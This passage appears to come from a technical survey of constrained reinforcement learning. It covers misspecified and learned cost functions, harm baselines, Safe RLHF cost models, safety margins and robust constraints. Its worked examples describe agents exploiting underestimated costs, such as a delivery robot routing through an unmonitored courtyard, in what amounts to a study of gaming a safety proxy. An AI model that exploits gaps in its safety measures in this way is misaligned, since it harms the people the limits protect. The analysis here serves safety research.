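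Discounting may explain why the agent leaves dirt undelivered. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty for not delivering it comes only at step 40. With the discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 at least 14 steps away counts for less than 1. The network's input also omits the step number, so the agent cannot tell when the penalty will come.

Osei also proposes a hard limit K on the cost, which would guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy reward minus K in every episode. One suggested way to enforce the limit is to end the episode after K violations, but this creates the termination gap described earlier. Suppose K is 1, and the robot picks up one unit of dirt and then covers another. The episode ends before step 40, so the cost for undelivered dirt is never added. The proxy reward is 2 and the recorded cost is 1, but the true reward is 0, below the guaranteed minimum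 of 1. Adding the cost for carried dirt whenever the episode ends would restore the identity, but the total cost would then be 2, which exceeds the limit.

### What to compare harm with

A cost function for harm also needs a baseline, and a harmful baseline can make a strict limit meaningless. The delivery robot's figures implicitly measure each route against leaving the parcel in the depot. If the baseline were route A instead, neither A nor B would cause any additional harm, and the robot could meet a limit of zero by always taking A.

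*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harmful to a person if it leads to a worse outcome for that person than an explicit reference action would have. In the paper's example, four patants each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. A limit on the average outcome would not capture this difference, because the patients who gain offset those who lose.

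Li and colleagues measure the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse, and the harm value, which is how much they lose on average. An agent can meet a limit on the rate alone by concentrating severe harm on a few people, and a limit on the value alone by harming many people slightly. Their method maximises the outcome minus a penalty for the harm rate, which they show is equivalent to maximising the outcome under a suitable cap on harm.

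The method was applied to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with one of four treatments as the reference. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 percent. With a penalty of 5, and under one assumption about how outcomes are related, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8 percent. A policy that always chose the reference treatment would have had a harm rate of zero by definition, however badly the patients fared.

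The harm rate also cannot be observed directly, because nobody sees how a patient who had surgery would have done on medication. Li and colleagues estimate it by assuming a correlation between the two outcomes, and they recommend trying several values because the correlation cannot be estimated from data. In their HIV results, though, the harm rate of the policy that ignored harm is identical for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though it depends on the correlation in their formula, so the table understates how much the assumption matters.

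Suppose surgery improves the outcome by 1 on average, and outcomes under each treatment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Surgery harms 24 percent of patients if the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments is 0, 16 percent if it is 0.5, and about 1 percent if it is 0.9. A 10 percent limit on the share of patients harmed would rule out giving everyone surgery in the first two cases and permit it in the third, although the data would look the same in all three.

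## Costs learned from people and demonstrations

Designers often cannot write down every way for a car to drive dangerously or for a chatbot to cause harm. People can usually recognise harm that they cannot define, so a learner can infer the cost from their judgements or behaviour. The inferred cost will contain errors. An agent can exploit a cost that is too low, while a cost that is too high makes the agent needlessly cautious and can make an achievable limit look infeasible.

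### Safety labels on segments of behaviour

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the reward and the threshold but not the true cost, which is either 0 or 1 for each state-action pair. Between rounds of training, an evaluator watches some of the agent's runs, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if the agent does anything unsafe in it.

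Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a pair is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product ∏ p(sₜ, aₜ). The usual way to fit p is to maximise the likelihood of the labels, which gives a loss of

−log ∏ p(sₜ, aₜ) for a safe segment and −log(1 − ∏ p(sₜ, aₜ)) for an unsafe one.

The second expression causes trouble when segments are long. If each of 500 steps has an estimated safety of 0.99, the product is only 0.0066. The model already predicts the "unsafe" label almost perfectly, so the label provides hardly any information about which step was to blame. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss, its gradients quickly vanished or exploded. They therefore replace 1 − ∏ p with ∏ (1 − p), and the loss for an unsafe segment becomes

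−Σ log(1 − p(sₜ, aₜ)).

This surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, so minimising it also limits the original. In effect, every step inherits the label of its segment, and the task becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels. The best estimate is the share of a pair's labelled appearances that fall in safe segments:

p*(s, a) = d_safe(s, a) / (d_safe(s, a) + d_unsafe(s, a)).

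The algorithm sets the cost to 1 if p* is below 1/2 and to 0 otherwise.

An unsafe pair appears only in unsafe segments, so it always gets a cost of 1. A safe pair can also wrongly get a cost of 1 if it often appears alongside unsafe ones. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a harmless bridge in ten labelled segments, and in seven of them it also drives through a crowd. Then p* for the bridge is 0.3, so the algorithm gives it a cost of 1. Since the only errors are overestimates, the inferred total cost is never below the true total. Any policy that meets the threshold under the inferred cost therefore also meets it under the true one.

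The result requires every pair to appear in the labelled data and the evaluator to make no mistakes. Occasional mistakes matter little, because an unsafe pair still gets a cost of 1 if more than half of its appearances are in segments labelled unsafe. Missing data are a bigger problem. For a pair missing from the labelled data, the formula gives 0/0, but the neural network that represents p in practice still outputs an estimate, which can be too low.

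Shorter segments reduce the overstatement, and labelling single steps removes it. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in the driving tasks and in tasks with small obstacles. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that the evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe. Every action would then have had a cost of 1, and a low cost limit would have looked impossible to meet.

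The table compares agents that learned the cost with agents that knew it, for some of the benchmark tasks.

| Task | Labels | Return: cost known | Return: cost learned | Violation: cost known | Violation: cost learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole runs | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
| Car Circle | Whole runs | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% of steps | 0.54% of steps |
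| Point Goal | Single steps | 26.16 | 24.65 | Cost 34.19, limit 40 | Cost 35.08, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | Single steps | 27.37 | 24.28 | Cost 41.67, limit 40 | Cost 41.25, limit 40 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned cost, since its figures are averages over six runs while the others come from the best run. On the other hand, a script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so none were wrong. Chirra and colleagues also tried loosening the threshold in Car Circle to offset the overstated cost. This raised the return, but it is guaranteed safe only if the designer loosens the threshold by no more than the overstatement, which is unknown.

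### Costs inferred from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a cost from an expert's behaviour, assuming the expert respects the limit. It usually also assumes the reward is known, because otherwise an expert who avoids a street could be obeying a rule or could have nothing to gain there. The learner alternates between training an agent under the current cost and raising the cost of things the agent does but the expert does not.

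*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to limits on average cost. Its algorithm stores every policy it finds. After each new policy, it looks for the cost function that maximizes the lowest average cost among the stored policies while keeping the expert's average cost within the threshold. The designer can fix the threshold in advance, because multiplying the threshold and the cost function by the same positive number doesn't change which policies satisfy the constraint.

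Suppose the delivery robot's expert faces only the harm limit of 2 and takes route A on a third of trips. The learner is given the rewards but not the harms, and costs cannot be negative. In the first round there is no cost, so the agent always takes A. The learner then assigns A the highest harm it can without raising the expert's average above 2, which gives A a harm of 6 and B a harm of 0. Under these costs, the best policy also takes A on a third of trips. The agent now matches the expert, so learning stops, although the true harms are 4 for A and 1 for B.

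This outcome is consistent with a theorem by Gaurav and colleagues, under which the final policy behaves like the expert's if no other policy earns the same reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned cost is correct. Their practical algorithm replaces the search over costs with an easier one, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, though they report that the algorithm still converged in experiments.

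The wrong cost causes no problem until something changes, such as the harm limit. If the designer later lowers the limit to 1, the robot takes A on a sixth of trips. This policy has a learned cost of 1, but its true harm is 1.5, which exceeds the limit.

### Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

The expert's behaviour in this example fits harms of 6 and 0, 4 and 1, or 3 and 1.5 equally well. The harm of routes the expert never takes is even harder to infer. One such route, D, might have a reward of 1, a delay of 1 and a true harm of 6. The expert would ignore D even if it were harmless, because mixing A and D within the harm limit would earn at most 5.5, while mixing A and B earns 6, so the demonstrations are compatible with a harm of zero for D.

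This error matters if the designer now adds the delay limit of 2. A robot that has learned the correct harms for A and B but a harm of zero for D then takes D on a quarter of its trips. It appears to meet both limits, but its true harm is 3.5.

Liu and colleagues call the inference problem ill-posed for this reason in their survey. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour. In the survey's grid example, the expert detours around the middle row, which a ban on that row explains. Bans on the top and bottom rows are also compatible with the path but would hardly have affected it, so the learner bans only the middle row.

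Preferring minimal constraints keeps the learner from trivially forbidding everything the expert did not do, but makes it more likely to allow things it should forbid. The learner assigns zero cost to anything the expert had no reason to try, which is why route D looked harmless. The designer has to decide which error is worse, because the demonstrations don't contain that information.

Whether the learner infers a constraint or a penalty also matters when the setting changes. In an example from the survey, the shortest path earns 10 but passes through a place the expert avoids, so the expert takes a path worth 9. Either a ban on the place or a penalty of 1.2 for passing through it would explain this choice. If the second path's value then drops to 8.6, an agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, which is worth 8.8 after the penalty, while an agent with the ban still avoids the place.

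### What the benchmark found

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained artificial experts under known constraints so they could check what other agents learned from the experts. They compared four methods. GACL adds a learned penalty directly to the reward, and BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. MECL looks for the constraint that makes the expert's behaviour most likely, while VICRL learns a distribution over possible constraints. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs that violated the true constraint.

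| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walking robot | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimming robot | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was reliably safe, even though the experts' recorded runs contained no violations. A low violation rate can also be misleading. GACL had the lowest rates on the highway, but its average rewards there were −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL. GACL seems to have learned a penalty so severe that the car could hardly do its task.

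The benchmark also tested learning from demonstrations that violate the constraint. As the share of half-cheetah demonstrations containing violations rose from 20 to 50 to 80 percent, the agents violated the constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped significantly at 80 percent.

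The delivery robot shows why demonstrators who violate the constraint lead the learner to understate cost. If the expert takes route A on half its trips, its true harm is 2.5, but the learner assumes that this behaviour meets the limit of 2. The learner then infers harms of 4 for A and 0 for B by the same steps as before, and the robot copies the expert's violation.

### Cost models for language models

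Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, as predicted by a learned reward model. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a separate cost model for harmfulness. The prompt x plays the part of the state and the answer y that of the action. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the problem, the aim is to

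maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The KL term keeps the model π close to its starting point π_ref, and τ is the threshold. Safe RLHF adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, as in the primal-dual method.

To train the cost model, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the more harmful one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they choose y over y′ is

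1 / (1 + exp(c(x, y′) − c(x, y))).

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so the cost model also trains on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. A cost above zero then means "unsafe".

Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the expected cost instead. Because this limits only the average, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

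Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because k answers have k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Suppose five safe answers start with the same cost, and every comparison and label has the same weight. The most harmful answer loses all four of its safety comparisons, and each loss raises its cost as much as its "safe" label lowers it. After the first update, its cost is positive, so the cost model classifies it as unsafe.

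Pandit and colleagues call this a structural flaw, which seems too strong. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores, so enough training on the labels can push all five below zero. The error should persist only if training stops early, the data are inconsistent, or something prevents the scores from spreading out.

They also criticize the cost model for reacting to keywords. It gave a cost of 0.70, which counts as "unsafe", to an answer that refused to help with social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical". If the cost model rates refusals as unsafe, a strict cost limit may leave the language model with no acceptable answer, even though refusing would have been safe.

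Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 answers labeled only as safe or unsafe. They then used the original and replacement cost models to screen 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, and human experts checked the answers that passed.

| Cost model | Answers passed | Confirmed safe | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |

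The older model rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues' model passed about eight times as many safe answers as the older one, although they describe it as about eight times better at identifying unsafe answers. It also passed nine times as many unsafe answers. Which model is preferable depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unnecessary rejection, and moving either model's cut-off would change the comparison.

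On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 106 answers from the language model trained against it as safe, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF. This is weak evidence, because an answer that exploits an error in the cost model would also count as safe. The human comparisons are more convincing, though they show a smaller advantage. Over 1,172 prompts, people judged the new language model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in about 59 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half.

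### A limit for every prompt

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a limit for each prompt. In its safety experiment, the language model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. The probability of refusal must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless prompt. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, so a difficult prompt can get a large penalty without affecting the easy ones. The algorithm uses an augmented Lagrangian, partly because ordinary multipliers lose their guarantees when the problem is not convex in the network's parameters.

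Constraint loss averaged 0.09 on the worst 5 percent of test prompts, compared with 0.31 under an average limit and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. The model also stayed closer to the reference on average. In their passage-ranking task, Hounie and colleagues tried to get the same effect by tightening the average limit, but the large violations remained.

Some prompts may have no answer that satisfies every constraint. Suppose the model must refuse each harmful prompt with probability at least 0.9 and each harmless one with probability at most 0.1, and annotators have labeled the same prompt both harmful and harmless. No model can meet both limits, and the two multipliers would grow without bound. Two nearly identical prompts with opposite labels can cause the same problem if the network cannot distinguish them.

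Hounie and colleagues handle overly strict limits by letting the algorithm relax them, with a penalty of β times the average squared relaxation. For the prompt in both groups, if only the limits determine the model's behavior, it refuses half the time and each limit loosens by 0.4. This minimizes the squared violation, but a designer would probably rather correct the label or always refuse.

The relaxation also affects prompts whose limits the model could have met. In the table, the shares of harmless answers come from a separate set of safety prompts, and the divergence figures from a separate set of ordinary instructions.

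| Version | Answers judged harmless | Divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 96% | 0.2 |
| β = 20 | 77% | 0.12 |
| β = 10 | 60% | 0.087 |

The unrelaxed model gave few harmful answers, so most of the limits were evidently achievable. As in the delivery example, a purely quadratic penalty makes the algorithm relax limits even when it does not have to. A learned cost model also judged the answers here, so the percentages may include harmless answers that it labeled harmful.

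### How a small training error becomes a large one

All these methods measure the error of the learned cost on the data used to fit it, while the harm depends on the error where the optimised policy ends up. If d(s, a) is the share of each pair in the training data and e(s, a) is true cost minus learned cost, the average size of the error in training is

Σ d(s, a) |e(s, a)|.

The true cost that the learned cost misses under the final policy is

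Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where μ is the policy's occupancy measure. The first sum can be tiny while the second is large if the policy often visits pairs that are rare in the data.

Route C, the one across the courtyard, has a true harm of 6. Suppose a learned cost gives it a harm of zero but is correct elsewhere. If 10 of 1,000 recorded trips use C, the average error in training is only 0.06. The best policy under both limits uses C on half its trips, which raises the average error to 3.

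Optimisation favours actions whose costs the learner has underestimated, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. If ten routes have the same reward and a true harm of 3, and the learned harm of each is independently 2 or 4 with equal probability, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one has a learned harm of 2. An agent with a limit of 2 chooses such a route and appears to meet the limit, although every route exceeds it.

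Chirra and colleagues found that the safety classifier was less accurate on trajectories containing states absent from its training data. But a learned cost can still work when a new agent is trained on it. They used the cost learned with a simple robot to train a four-legged one without collecting new labels.

| Task for the four-legged robot | Return: true cost | Return: transferred cost | Violation: true cost | Violation: transferred cost |
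|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% of steps | 0.18% of steps |
| Goal | 1.45 | 1.20 | Cost 40.86, limit 40 | Cost 37.31, limit 40 |

The transferred cost led to fewer violations and less reward, which suggests that the cost was too high. The experiment used only three runs per task. The two robots also faced the same surroundings, so the second may not have gone far beyond the labelled data.

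### Errors in the estimated long-run cost

Even when the cost of every action is correct, the learner can misestimate a policy's total cost. One source of error is sampling. If the delivery robot takes route A on a third of its trips, its average harm is exactly 2, but each trip has a harm of either 4 or 1. An average over 50 trips has a standard error of 0.2, so the learner will often see a violation where there is none, or miss one. Quadrupling the number of trips halves the standard error.

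In longer tasks, the learner usually predicts future cost with a neural network that bases its estimate at each step on its estimate for the next step. If these estimates are inconsistent by 0.02 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the predicted total can be wrong by 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. A language model that gives a single answer has no later steps, so the cost of that answer is the total.

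The two kinds of error have different consequences.

| What is wrong | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an action | The agent exploits the error while recorded cost stays within the limit | The agent avoids safe actions, or the limit looks infeasible |
| Estimated long-run total | The agent exceeds the limit, and the recorded costs show it | The agent gives up reward, and recorded cost ends up below the limit |

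The designer can check the estimated total by running the finished policy many times and adding up the recorded costs. If the result differs from the estimate, more runs or a better estimator will help. Neither will reveal an error in the cost function, because every run uses the same faulty function. To find that kind of error, someone has to look at what the agent did.

### Whether new labels close the gap

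Collecting labels throughout training lets the evaluator judge the behaviour the agent is moving towards. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels only when a run contains enough states the evaluator has not seen. Requests become rarer as the agent's behaviour stabilises. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and produced better results than random sampling or choosing the runs on which the classifier was least certain, which each had a budget of 2,000.

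They suggest that new labels correct underestimated costs more readily than overestimated ones. If the learned cost of a state is too low, the agent visits the state, the evaluator labels it, and the learner raises the cost. If the cost is too high, the agent avoids the state, so no new labels arrive to correct it. This fits an experiment in which the learner kept only the labels from roughly the last two rounds and became overly cautious. The asymmetry is a hypothesis, though, and forgetting old labels could have caused some of the excess caution by itself.

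On route C, the robot would have to cross the courtyard and do harm before anyone could label the harm. That is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a street. The evaluator must also recognise the harm. If it happens out of sight, new labels will repeat the original mistake.

The amount of labelling is another obstacle. In Point Circle, the evaluator judged about 890 whole runs. In Point Goal, where the learned cost closely matched the true one, the evaluator judged each of the 1,000 steps in 7,892 runs. That makes almost 8 million labels, which only a script could supply.

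## Margins and worst-case costs, and how they shrink the feasible set

New labels cannot remove every error from a cost function, so designers can also allow for the errors that remain. They can lower the threshold by a margin, or require the constraint to hold under every cost function that might be correct. Both approaches rule out some safe policies, and a large enough allowance for error rules out every safe policy.

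### A margin for a bounded error

Suppose the recorded cost ĉ understates the true cost c by at most e at any step. Discounting and adding up the errors gives, for every policy π,

J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π) + e + γe + γ²e + … = J_ĉ(π) + e/(1 − γ).

If the designer lowers the threshold on recorded cost from d to d − e/(1 − γ), any policy that meets the lower threshold keeps true harm within d. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and d = 2, the margin e/(1 − γ) is 1, which halves the threshold.

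No feasible policy remains when the margin exceeds the gap between the limit and the safest policy's recorded cost. If the lowest recorded cost of any policy is 1.5 and the limit is 2, a margin of 1 excludes every policy, even if the recorded costs are correct. To keep the safest policy, e can be at most 0.005, or 0.0005 if the discount factor is 0.999. With several limits, a single policy has to meet all the tightened limits at once. If both of the delivery robot's limits are 2.6, taking routes A and B half the time each keeps both costs 0.1 below their limits. A margin of 0.2 on each limit makes the problem infeasible, although the robot could still meet either tightened limit alone.

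A smaller margin costs some reward. Write Δ for the margin and ξ for the room that the safest policy leaves. The agent can meet the tightened limit by using the safest policy in a share Δ/ξ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest. The loss is therefore at most Δ/ξ times the difference in reward between the two policies. For the delivery robot with only routes A and B and the harm limit of 2, ξ is 1 and the difference is 2, so a margin of 0.5 costs at most 1 unit of reward. (It costs exactly 1 here, because the robot has no better way to reduce harm.)

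The harder problem is finding e. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a fixed bound on the error does not fit many realistic cases, because a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Even when the cost is always 0 or 1, missing one dangerous action makes e equal to 1. With γ = 0.99, the margin is then 100, which is also the highest total cost that any policy could reach. The total missed cost may be much smaller, such as 0.1 if the dangerous action makes up 0.1 percent of the policy's discounted steps. But to use that smaller figure as the margin, the designer would have to know how often the final policy takes an action that nobody has flagged.

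### Tightening against estimation error

Margins have firmer theoretical support when the cost function is correct and the agent only has to estimate how the world responds to its actions. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) solved the problem with every limit tightened by a small amount. Their algorithm finds a policy that violates no constraints, and the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. With the best earlier guarantee of this kind, the number of samples grew as 1/ε⁵.

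*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives the size of the margin explicitly. The learner can query a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner uses a primal-dual method, and a number f bounds the errors in its planning and cost estimates. Its goal is either relaxed feasibility, which allows a small constraint violation, or strict feasibility, which allows none.

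| Goal | Threshold used in training | Reward lost, at most | Violation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | d + 2f | 4f | 6f |
| Strict feasibility | d − 4f | 16f/(ξ(1 − γ)) | 0 |

Both guarantees hold with high probability. With γ = 0.99, ξ = 1 and f = 0.001, the relaxed version loses at most 0.004 of reward, while the strict version may lose up to 1.6. The strict guarantee requires f to be at most ξ/6, which limits the tightening to two-thirds of ξ.

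The table also shows why strict feasibility needs more data when the room is small. To lose less than ε reward, the strict version needs f proportional to εξ(1 − γ), while the relaxed version only needs f proportional to ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, so strict feasibility should need about 1/(ξ²(1 − γ)²) times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. The paper's bounds differ by exactly this factor.

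The same pattern appears in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) assumes no simulator, so the agent learns by acting in episodes of H steps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) constrains the long-run average cost per step. The next table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

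| Setting | Data for relaxed feasibility | Data for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator | N/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | N/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²) samples |
| Discounted and linear in k features, with a simulator | k²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples | k²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²) samples |
| Episodes of H steps, no simulator | NH³/ε² episodes | NH⁵/(ε²ξ²) episodes |
| Long-run average, with a simulator | N(B + L)/ε² samples | N(B + L)/(ε²ξ²) samples |

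N is the number of state-action pairs, and ε is the allowed loss of reward and, under relaxed feasibility, the allowed violation. In the last row, B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent settles into states that it keeps revisiting, and L is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost. ξ is always how far the safest policy stays below the limit, in that setting's units. For example, if an episode has 100 steps, strict feasibility needs about 100 times as many episodes as relaxed feasibility when the safest policy stays 10 below the limit, and about 10,000 times as many when it stays 1 below.

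Better algorithms cannot remove this penalty in general. Wei and colleagues construct problems in which strict feasibility needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ξ². Liu, Li and Yang reach the same conclusion for learning without a simulator, using an earlier lower bound for learning with one. A simulator can generate ordinary episodes, so an agent that learns from episodes can't beat the best simulator-based method. For problems with very many states, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) gives bounds on regret and total violation that both contain 1/ξ, but it proves no matching lower bound, so that dependence may be avoidable. The result by Stradi and colleagues that needs no room is consistent with these findings because it lets violations accumulate during learning.

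These zero-violation guarantees cover only the average violation of the policy that the algorithm returns, which is a random mixture of the policies from training. The agent may still violate the limit while it learns. The strict version of the algorithm by Liu, Li and Yang also needs ξ as an input, so the designer must already know how much room the safest policy leaves.

More importantly, both Liu papers assume that the agent knows the cost function and learns only the transitions. The results extend to costs estimated from samples, but if the sensor is broken, more samples make the agent more certain of the wrong cost.

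### Constraints that must hold in the worst case

A robust constraint must hold for every possibility in an uncertainty set that the designer specifies. If the uncertainty is about the cost and U is the set of possible cost functions, the constraint is

max J_c(π) ≤ d, with the maximum over all c in U.

If U contains every cost within e of the recorded one at each step, the worst case adds e at every step, which gives the basic margin again. The designer can also give each state-action pair its own bound e(s, a), to put the margin where they expect errors. The worst case is ĉ(s, a) + e(s, a), which the agent can train on as an ordinary cost.

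The worst-case cost is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so the splitting method of Grontas and colleagues can handle it when the dynamics are known. If the set of possible costs is a list of candidates, the constraint becomes one ordinary cost limit per candidate.

A longer list is safer but leaves fewer feasible policies. The expert demonstrations fit three pairs of harms for routes A and B: 6 and 0, 4 and 1, or 3 and 1.5. Suppose the designer lowers the harm limit to 1 and requires policies to meet it under all three pairs. The first pair allows route A on at most a sixth of trips, and the second allows only route B. No policy meets the limit under the third, because even route B has a harm of 1.5. The robust problem is therefore infeasible, although the true harms are 4 and 1 and always taking B would be safe.

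Most research on robust constraints concerns the transitions instead. For a set 𝒫 of transition models, the problem is to

maximise min J^P(π) subject to max Jᵢ^P(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where the minimum and the maxima run over all P in 𝒫. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) states the discounted version of this problem, with utilities that must stay above a floor. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, solve it for one constraint with a robust primal-dual method. In terms of costs, each round has three steps:

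1. Evaluate the current policy's reward under the model that is worst for reward, and its cost under the model that is worst for cost.
2. Raise the multiplier λ in proportion to the worst-case violation, subtract a small fraction of λ for stability, and keep the result between 0 and 2/(ξ(1 − γ)).
3. Change the policy in the direction that most increases worst-case reward minus λ times worst-case cost.

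Here ξ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint even under the worst-case model. Wang and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, and they prove that the policy their method finds satisfies the constraint under every model in the set. However, the model that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for cost, and the set of worst-case occupancy measures need not be convex. The usual proof of strong duality relies on that convexity, so solving the dual problem may not give the best robust policy.

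Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, avoid multipliers for this reason. In their problem the agent minimises one average cost while limiting others, and their algorithm minimises

max( g₀/Λ, maxᵢ (gᵢ − dᵢ + ζ) ),

where g₀ is the worst-case cost to be minimised, gᵢ is the worst-case value of constraint i, Λ is a large constant and ζ is a small margin. Each update works on whichever term is largest, so a violated constraint takes priority over the main cost. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ if some policy leaves room and as 1/ε⁶ otherwise, compared with 1/ε² for a similar problem without robustness. If the limits conflict, minimising this expression with a large enough Λ leads to the policy whose largest violation is smallest.

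Even a small uncertainty set can rule out every policy. In the contamination model, which both papers analyse, the next state follows the designer's model with probability 1 − R and can be any state with probability R. Suppose the robot can get stuck in a doorway, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. Under the designer's model, its current policy never leads it there. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of being stuck is 100. If R is 0.001, the robot in the worst case moves to the doorway with that probability at every step, which raises the policy's worst-case cost from 0 to about 9. Every other policy faces the same risk, so none can meet a limit of 5.

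If the true transition model lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that runs out of battery because the simulator was inaccurate. If the set allows for a battery that drains up to 10 percent faster than expected and the real one drains 20 percent faster, the drone may crash even though its policy meets every robust constraint. A set of transition models also doesn't correct a misspecified cost, because the agent uses the same faulty cost under every model.

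### Margins and the courtyard route

Where the designer puts the margin matters a lot, as route C shows. This route crosses the courtyard, where the sensor records no harm although the true harm is 6. Under the original limits of 2, the robot takes routes A and C half the time each, and the true harm averages 5.

Suppose the designer suspects the sensor and lowers the harm limit from 2 to 0.8. Route A has a recorded harm of 4, so the robot can take it on only a fifth of trips. It takes C on the rest, because C has no recorded harm. Recorded harm falls to 0.8, but true harm rises to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. True harm rises by half a unit for each unit the limit is lowered, until the limit reaches zero and the robot always takes C.

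Covering the sensor's whole error would take a margin of 6, which lowers the limit to −4 and excludes every route, because recorded harm is never negative. The designer can instead add 6 to the recorded harm of C and only 0.2 to that of A and B. The harms used in training are then 4.2 for A, 1.2 for B and 6 for C. Route C is now worse than A in both reward and harm, with the same delay, so the robot has no reason to take it. But harm and delay sum to at least 5.2 on every route, while the limits sum to 4, so the original conflict between the limits is visible again.

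| Correction | Resulting policy | Reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C half each | 9.5 | 5 |
| Harm limit lowered to 0.8 | A on 20% of trips, C on 80% | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Harm limit lowered by 6 | None feasible | – | – |
| 0.2 added to every route | A on 45% of trips, C on 55% | 9.45 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 added to A and B, 2 to C | Always C | 9 | 6 |
| 0.2 added to A and B, 6 to C | None feasible | – | – |

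The fifth row shows that a partial correction can be worse than none. If the designer knows about the courtyard but thinks the sensor misses only 2 units of harm there, C alone uses up the whole harm limit. The robot can no longer combine C with route A, which is actually less harmful, so it always takes C. The conflict between the limits reappears only when the designer adds more than 2.4 to C.

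The correct charges reduce reward only slightly if the limits are compatible. With the harm limit alone, the robot takes A on about 27 percent of trips and B on the rest. Its reward is 5.6, compared with 6 for the best truly feasible policy, and its true harm is 1.8.

A margin therefore works when the designer knows roughly where the cost may be wrong and can bound the error there. It doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody has listed. A designer who had never heard of the courtyard would have no reason to give C a larger margin than the other routes, as in the fourth row of the table.

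### Limits on departing from a trusted policy

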